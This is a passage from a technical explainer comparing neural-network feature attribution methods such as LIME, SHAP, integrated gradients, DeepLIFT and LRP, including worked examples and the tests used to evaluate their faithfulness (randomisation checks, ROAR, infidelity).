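where $z$ records which features copy $x_z$ keeps. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations, such as those that use many features. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

The choice of weights changes the answer even for $h$. There are four possible copies, and the output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, the results are:

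| Weights on the copies | Attribution |
|---|---|
| All equal | (½, ½) |
| Halved for each missing feature | (⅔, ⅔) |
| Zero if both features are missing | (1, 1) |

With equal weights, $g$ predicts ¾ instead of 1 for the original input, the one it is meant to explain. If the copy that lacks both features gets zero weight, $g$ fits the other three perfectly and its coefficients agree with occlusion. LIME's coefficients can therefore be the answer to either question about $h$, depending on the weights, and a user who keeps the default weights may not know which. KernelSHAP uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values.

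Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because its altered copies may all lie in a flat region of the function. They also say it requires a lot of computation for images, because the number of copies needed grows with the number of pixels.

### What the shortcuts save

In this table, a run is one forward pass through the model, a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and $n$ is the number of features.

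| Method | Attribution for $h$ | Model calls | Reference input | Axioms it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (1, 1) | 1 gradient | None | Completeness, sensitivity, linearity |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | 1 gradient | Zero, implicitly | Completeness, sensitivity |
| SmoothGrad | (1, 1) | About 50 gradients | None | Completeness, sensitivity |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | 1 modified gradient | None | Completeness, sensitivity, dummy, linearity, implementation invariance |
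| LRP, epsilon rule | (1, 1), or (½, ½) without the bias | 1 modified gradient | Zero, implicitly | Completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (½, ½) | 1 modified gradient and 1 run | Baseline | Implementation invariance |
| Grad-CAM | Does not apply | 1 gradient | None | Completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (1, 1) | $n + 1$ runs | Replacement values | Completeness |
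| RISE | (½, ½) if $p = ½$ | 1 run per mask | Replacement values | Completeness, dummy |
| LIME | (½, ½) to (1, 1) | 1 run per copy | Replacement values | Completeness, sensitivity |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | 20 to 300 gradients | Baseline | None, if the gradient exists along the path |
| Exact Shapley value | (½, ½) | $2^n$ runs | Baseline | None |

Only the methods based on a single backward pass reliably take little compute. Occluding every pixel of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,177 runs of the model, far more work than integrated gradients. Covering the same image with non-overlapping squares of 16 by 16 pixels takes only 197 runs. Perturbation methods are worth the compute mainly when gradients are unavailable, for instance because the model is a set of decision trees or runs on another company's servers.

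Computing 300 gradients instead of one may not matter much when explaining a single prediction, but it matters more when developers need attributions at every training step, for example to penalise a network for using a spurious feature. Hesse and colleagues cite a case where using integrated gradients this way made training thirty times slower. DeepLIFT gives a complete attribution with nearly the least computation of any method in the table, and *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) still presents it as the less computationally demanding alternative to integrated gradients.

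Saliency maps, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM also need no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a limitation of plain gradients and guided backpropagation, because these methods describe only how the network behaves at the input itself. Users still have to choose a noise level for SmoothGrad and a layer for Grad-CAM, and either choice can change the map.

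## How far do the two families differ in what they compute?

Whether a method is axiomatic or heuristic is a poor guide to the attributions it will return. For the single unit $h$, the heuristic DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, while gradient times input and occlusion give attributions twice as large. You can compare the methods more systematically by their axioms, formulas and outputs on real data.

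### Methods against axioms

In this table, "yes" means a method satisfies the axiom wherever the gradients it needs exist, and "no" means at least one counterexample exists. Linearity here concerns networks that run side by side and then have their outputs added.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
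| Shapley value, single baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule, no multiplying units | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME, all copies, no penalty | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient; gradient times input | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, epsilon rule with bias, ReLU network | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
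| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Hesse and colleagues list the entries for integrated gradients and the two gradient methods, and Ancona and colleagues list those for Shapley values. Most of the other entries follow from formulas and counterexamples given earlier.

DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, the dummy axiom and symmetry because its attributions depend on a network's wiring. Suppose we take the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against it, replace $a$ with $3a$ in both, and subtract the second from the first. The combined network always outputs 0, so neither input matters and the inputs are interchangeable. At $(1, 1)$, DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second. The combined network therefore gets $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which violates all three axioms.

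LIME can break the dummy axiom if its weights are badly chosen. Suppose $h$ has a third input that it ignores, and LIME weights all copies equally except the one with every feature missing, which it gives zero weight. The coefficients are then ⅝, ⅝ and ⅛, with the ⅛ going to the ignored input. If the weight halves for each missing feature instead, the ignored input gets 0. Sampling the copies or penalising complicated explanations can also make LIME violate sensitivity and linearity.

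Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have identical rows, but they differ on continuity, another property that Ancona and colleagues list. Continuity requires nearly identical inputs to get nearly identical attributions. For $\min(a, b)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1.01, 1)$. The Shapley value gives each feature ½ at both points.

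### Slopes measured in different places

Several heuristics turn out to be variations on one formula. Ancona and colleagues consider every route through a network from a feature to the output. They multiply the weights along each route by a factor for each nonlinear unit on it, and add up the routes. Multiplying the total by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the attribution. If $\sigma$ is a unit's function, $z$ its input and $z'$ its input at the baseline, the factors are:

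| Method | Factor for each unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $\sigma(z) / z$ |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')) / (z - z')$ |

The slope and the LRP ratio are both 1 for an active ReLU, where $\sigma(z) = z$, and both 0 for an inactive one. LRP with this rule is therefore identical to gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Gradient times input always satisfies implementation invariance, which is why LRP with the bias included gave the same attributions for the two equivalent networks above.

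If the network also has no biases, a zero baseline makes $z'$ zero at every unit. DeepLIFT's factor then equals LRP's, and all three methods give the same attributions.

Methods that never calculate a gradient can also be described in terms of slopes. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion equals the feature's value times the average slope of the model's output as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Each step in a Shapley ordering works the same way, except that some other features may still be at the baseline. Integrated gradients averages the slope while all the features move together. In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so these methods agree.

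Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially for simple models, but not for networks that multiply signals. They illustrate this with $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the output rises by 1. Integrated gradients attributes ¾ of this to $x_1$ and ¼ to $x_2$, but their formula for DeepLIFT gives each feature 1, for a total of 2.

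### Networks without bias terms

Hesse and colleagues found a class of networks on which gradient times input equals integrated gradients exactly. If a network has no biases and its only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and common pooling operations, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by the same number:

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$$

The gradient is then the same at every point $\alpha x$ on the line from the zero baseline to $x$, so one gradient calculation gives the average that integrated gradients uses.

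For example, $\text{ReLU}(a + b)$ outputs 2 at $(1, 1)$. Both slopes are 1 all along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both give $(1, 1)$. Adding a bias of −1 produces $h$, and the two methods then disagree because the unit is off for the first half of the line.

On networks without biases, gradient times input therefore satisfies every axiom in the table, but it still differs from the Shapley value. For $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ at $(3, 1)$, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give $(3, -1)$, while the Shapley value is $(2.5, -0.5)$ and occlusion gives $(2, -1)$.

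Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The gap is the average relative difference between the attributions from gradient times input and those from integrated gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
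|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. The small gaps that remain come from approximating the integral with a sum.

Getting complete attributions this way takes little compute, but it is only an option for someone who can train the network to suit the method. It doesn't help explain an existing network that has biases. A network without biases must also output 0 for an all-zero input, and the shortcut fixes the baseline at zero. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking first whether a particular model can do without its biases.

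### What three axioms force

As mentioned earlier, Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) push methods towards gradient times input. Their proof uses a Taylor expansion to split a smooth model into a linear part, which matches the model's value and slopes at a chosen point, and a remainder $R$. The three axioms fix the attribution of the linear part, just as they did for $3a - 2b$. If the chosen point is the input itself, this gives

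$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The first term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline.

The equation alone puts no limit on the second term. To get one, Taimeskhanov and Garreau restrict features to values between 0 and 1 and add a continuity condition. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\delta$, their attributions at $x$ must not differ by more than $L_x \delta$. It follows that

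$$\lVert \phi(x, R) \rVert \le \frac{L_x\, d\, M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, the fastest rate at which its slopes change.

The bound is zero for a linear model, but it can be very loose for other models. For $ab$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives $(1, 1)$ and the Shapley value gives $(½, ½)$, a distance of 0.71. Here $M = 1$ and, for Shapley values, $L_x = 2$, so the bound is 2, which is twice the output being explained. The factor $d$ makes the bound even looser for images, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

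The bound gives no information for ReLU networks, because their slopes jump at every kink. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to these networks by smoothing the kinks and then shrinking the smoothing to zero, but this makes the curvature and the bound grow without limit.

Integrated gradients doesn't even meet the continuity condition. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000(a - b))$ changes a model's output by at most 0.01, but at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline it changes the integrated gradients by 10 for $a$ and −10 for $b$. A direct calculation does give a bound of $M\sqrt{d}/2$ for this method, which is exact for $ab$ but again useless for ReLU networks.

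The theorem therefore only weakly supports the idea that all these methods share the defects of gradient times input, such as a tendency to highlight edges. Hesse and colleagues' measurements also count against that idea, since gradient times input and integrated gradients differed by 79–98% on ordinary image networks.

### Linear models fitted in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as linear approximations of the network. Each fits a linear model over a particular set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood, to match either the network's outputs or its slopes.

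| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Changes to one feature at a time | Outputs |
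| LIME | Copies with features missing, weighted towards the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with features missing, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Integrated gradients belongs here because it averages the network's slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, and these averages are the coefficients of the linear model that best matches those slopes. This is because the average of a varying quantity is the constant that approximates it with the least squared error.

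LIME and KernelSHAP solve the same regression and differ only in how they weight the altered copies of the input. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a copy missing one feature 70 times the weight of a copy missing five, and it gives a copy missing nine the same weight as a copy missing one. KernelSHAP therefore depends heavily on how the network behaves when almost all features are missing, which has little effect on LIME.

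The framework groups methods from both families together but leaves out guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. Han and colleagues also use it to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. For example, $a + b - 1$ matches $h$ exactly near $(1, 1)$, but at $(0, 0)$ it gives −1 instead of 0.

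The theorem shows that it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. The neighbourhood used in the proof may be one that nobody cares about, so the theorem doesn't show that every method fails somewhere that matters.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by whether the explanation recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return a linear model's weights, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, along with versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input that skip the multiplication. But this criterion is appropriate only if the user wants slopes. Someone who asks where an investment's final value came from needs the multiplication, and integrated gradients loses completeness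 without it.

The two standards conflict for $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$ with a zero baseline. The output is 0 at both points, so completeness requires an attribution of 0. The gradient at $x = 1$ is about −3.14, which correctly describes how the function changes near the input but not the difference from the baseline. Han and colleagues use functions like this to argue that methods which switch features on and off are unreliable for continuous data, because they miss how the function varies between the baseline and the input.

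Han and colleagues also compared the methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. Gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar attributions, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed a second group. On this network, how closely two methods agreed depended more on what they measure than on whether they are based on axioms.

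### How often the outputs disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and most looked at the top five to ten.

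Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a collection of photographs. Their main example was a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, which records scores for the risk of reoffending. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.

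The pairs that agreed most were gradients with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed more. Part of the disagreement problem therefore comes from the old difference between slopes and contributions, which would remain even if every method worked perfectly.

Disagreement was greater for text. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

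Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Requiring features to have the same position is strict, since two methods that swap first and second place count as disagreeing on both features. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with softer versions. Counting shared features is lenient when there are few to choose from. For COMPAS, they compared the top five of seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, close to the 75% below which they called disagreement non-trivial.

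One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control during training how much the methods disagree. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement produced this way is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose when methods disagree. They showed 25 data scientists and researchers, 12 of them from the original interviews, five pairs of COMPAS explanations selected for strong disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory, stability or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. A further 23% were that LIME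 and SHAP suit tabular data.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Measures of faithfulness can also conflict, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines this problem for tabular data.

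## How are attributions tested when the right answer is unknown?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary neural network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some tests change the network and check whether the attributions change too. Others change the input and check whether the output responds as the attributions imply. Both rely on assumptions about how a faithful attribution would behave, and methods that do well on one test often do badly on another.

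### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains a trained network's predictions ought to change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, because the network can no longer recognise anything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until nothing the network had learned was left, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact.

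Their second test shuffles the labels of the training images instead. They trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same explanations for CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not have been about the link between scans and diagnoses.

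Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were random. Their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of layers were randomized, a heatmap of a bird still showed the bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so with a zero baseline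 their attributions are zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up even if the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

### Rules that lose track of the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way in a small convolutional network with random weights. Its filters scan the image patch by patch, a ReLU follows each filter, and the class score is a weighted sum of the results. The gradient for one patch $y$ is

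$$\sum_i V_i\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

where $w_i$ is a filter and $V_i$ is the weight of its output in the class score. The last factor is 1 if the patch activates the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The $V_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise.

Guided backpropagation drops the terms with negative $V_i$. Every filter that the patch activates resembles the patch slightly. The remaining weights are all positive, so the random differences between these filters average out and the sum is roughly a copy of the patch. Together, these copies reproduce the input image. Choosing another class changes the $V_i$, but the average over many filters stays about the same. About a thousand filters are enough for a close copy when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

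The theorem covers only random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained network. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for each class they explained, while the gradient map changed greatly.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found a different cause in versions of LRP that pass back only positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other. Explanations of two different classes start with relevance $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One layer down, these become $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. After five layers they are about $(0.505, 0.495)$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$, so the two explanations are nearly the same.

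In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of the form $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of $c$, so the layers nearest the output can only make the whole heatmap stronger or weaker, even though the last layer decides between classes. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes this difference too.

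Sixt and colleagues tested for this effect in two standard image networks and found it in nearly every modified backpropagation rule they tried. One version of LRP gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The main exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which matches gradient times input on ReLU networks. DeepLIFT avoids the effect because its positive and negative contributions interact during the backward pass. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also became insensitive to the class. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's maps change when the weights are random.

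Mixing LRP rules only partly solved the problem. The mix used the basic rule in the final layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional layers. In one network, this let the final layers brighten or darken regions of the heatmap, but not change which details appeared within them. In the other network, a ResNet-50, the maps still converged.

A simpler check is to compare the explanations for two classes on the same image. Kavak and Wachinger measured the similarity between the heatmaps for the correct class and a random other class, with 1 meaning identical. On ResNet-50 networks, the similarity was 0.9999 for the deconvnet, 0.98 for guided backpropagation and 0.86 for Guided Grad-CAM.

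### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may decide the result of comparing heatmaps from trained and random networks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights it, and the heatmap for a random network may too. In that case, similar heatmaps don't count against the attribution method.

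Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things from a random one. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was random. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient.

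This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the network, but not that it responds to the final layers, because training for the new task probably changed the early layers too, and guided backpropagation does reflect those. Sixt and colleagues had already confirmed a bug in the original experiment that kept its guided backpropagation maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. Their evidence that two classes get nearly the same map remains valid.

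Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a method can pass by producing noise. The test often compares heatmaps $A$ and $B$ using the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero and the method appears to respond strongly to the randomisation. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of why they pass. The same weakness affects comparisons between classes.

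Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should score near zero both before and after randomisation. In one network with connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with their original values, so it was reasonable for the heatmap to stay similar.

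Their own experiment covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured how well the attributions matched the change in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of the randomisation results. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, but their mathematical point about noise doesn't depend on that. The two results may be compatible. If a photograph has one main object, a map of that object can do well in the covering experiment even if it would be the same for every class.

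*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these maps as representing the input information used in the decision, rather than scores for each input. Under this interpretation, the maps could still help someone spot a spurious feature, but they would not be feature attributions in the sense used here.

Randomisation tests work best for ruling methods out. If a method produces almost the same heatmap for a cat and a dog, the heatmap cannot explain why the network chose one over the other, but a heatmap that changes might still be noise.

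### Deleting and restoring features

A more direct approach is to remove the features with the highest attributions and see what happens to the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give definitions of the most common tests:

- Deletion and insertion, introduced earlier, remove or restore features in order, starting with the highest attribution, and average the output along the way. Good deletion scores are low and good insertion scores are high.
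- Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when someone removes a chosen set of important features. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in output when someone keeps only that set. Lower is better, despite the name.

Suppose a network recognises a dog from its face or tail. Its score for "dog" is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only the face and 0.7 with only the tail. The grass behind the dog doesn't affect the score.

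An attribution that ranks the face first, the tail second and the grass third gives deletion scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Its insertion scores are 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.65. Moving the grass to first place worsens both averages, to 0.625 for deletion and 0.425 for insertion, so both tests detect the mistake.

If an explanation selects only the face, its sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, which is good. Its comprehensiveness is $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, which is poor, because the tail can replace the face. Both measurements are correct, since the face is nearly enough for the prediction but the prediction doesn't depend on it much.

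With real images, deletion also creates off-distribution inputs, which can lower the score by themselves. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it. A large drop in a deletion test may therefore have little to do with which pixels were important.

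As described earlier, the replacement can also favour attributions with a similar baseline, as may have happened with Kavak and Wachinger's noise baselines.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network after each removal, in a test they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed attributions for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the modified images. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced, because those pixels contain the information that matters.

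They compared 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs. They trained five networks for each combination of method, collection and share of pixels, well over a thousand in total. They used a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector as controls.

Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than the single estimates it averages, at 15 times the computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: one squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps. Integrated gradients used a black baseline and only 25 steps, so its result applies to one common configuration, not to every method that satisfies the same axioms.

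Retraining tests what a new network can learn without the removed pixels, rather than what the original network uses. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the earlier pneumonia example, if the hospital's watermark is removed because a faithful heatmap highlights it, a new network can learn to use the lungs and may be just as accurate. In that case, ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a bad score.

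An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows the same shift. They generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Removing those 12 soon reduced a linear model's accuracy when it wasn't retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that retraining correctly exposes a bad ranking. But the data also contained a large random disturbance that affected all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so the original model did depend on them, as deletion without retraining indicated. ROAR correctly showed that these features were uninformative about the label, but not that the original model ignored them.

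Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can detect where pixels are missing. If a heatmap removes a bird-shaped region, the shape of the hole may reveal the bird.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a method can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the network. In their example, an input consists of two coin flips and the label is the first one. The explanation is either the first flip or the second, depending on the model. Replacing every explanation with "the first flip" discards all information about the model, but it improves the ROAR score because removing the first flip always destroys the information about the label.

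They then tested whether something similar happens with photographs. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, since the blur uses only the heatmap. But blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later test designed to fix some of ROAR's problems.

This doesn't prove that the tests are biased, because blurring can make a noisy estimate more accurate without adding information, just as averaging repeated measurements does. The control experiment is more convincing. On a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area:

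| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing a rectangle of pixels gets a much better ROAR score than removing randomly scattered ones, although neither choice depends on a network. A new network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle removes a whole region. ROAR therefore rewards heatmaps with large, smooth highlights. This could partly explain why Grad-CAM was among the best methods on ROAR in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). It also makes the poor results of speckled gradient maps harder to interpret, because a random scatter of pixels is not the lowest baseline a method could be compared with.

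### Predicting the effect of a change

Most of these tests use only the ranking of the features. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure in 2019 that also uses the size of the attributions. If an attribution says how much each feature contributes, adding up the attributions of the removed features should predict the fall in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^T I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

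Here $I$ is a random change to the input. For a feature with value 1 and a baseline of 0, subtracting 1 removes the feature, and the prediction $\phi^T I$ includes its full attribution. Lower infidelity is better.

The user has to choose which changes to test, and this can decide which method wins. The earlier unit $h(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 0 if either input or both are zero. The infidelity of three attributions for this unit at $(1, 1)$ is:

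| Attribution | Remove one input at a time | Remove both | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½), integrated gradients | ¼ | 0 | 1/6 |
| (⅔, ⅔) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| (1, 1), occlusion | 0 | 1 | ⅓ |

Occlusion scores best if the test removes one input at a time, because its attributions are the effects of those removals. If the test removes both inputs together, integrated gradients scores best. If all three removals are equally likely, the best attribution is $(⅔, ⅔)$, which neither method gives. LIME gave this attribution earlier for a particular choice of weights.

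### When the criteria conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations of the same prediction in the opposite order from either of the others. Their example has four features, all with value 1, and a baseline of zero. The output is 20 with all four features present. Removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The outputs for the relevant pairs are:

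| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

They compare three attributions. Infidelity tests the removal of single features, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
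|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The second and third attributions show the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives an output of 7, while keeping only 3 and 4 gives 6, so the second attribution scores better on sufficiency. Removing features 2 and 3 leaves an output of 5, while removing 3 and 4 leaves only 1, so the third scores better on comprehensiveness. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, yet it scores worst on both measures. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

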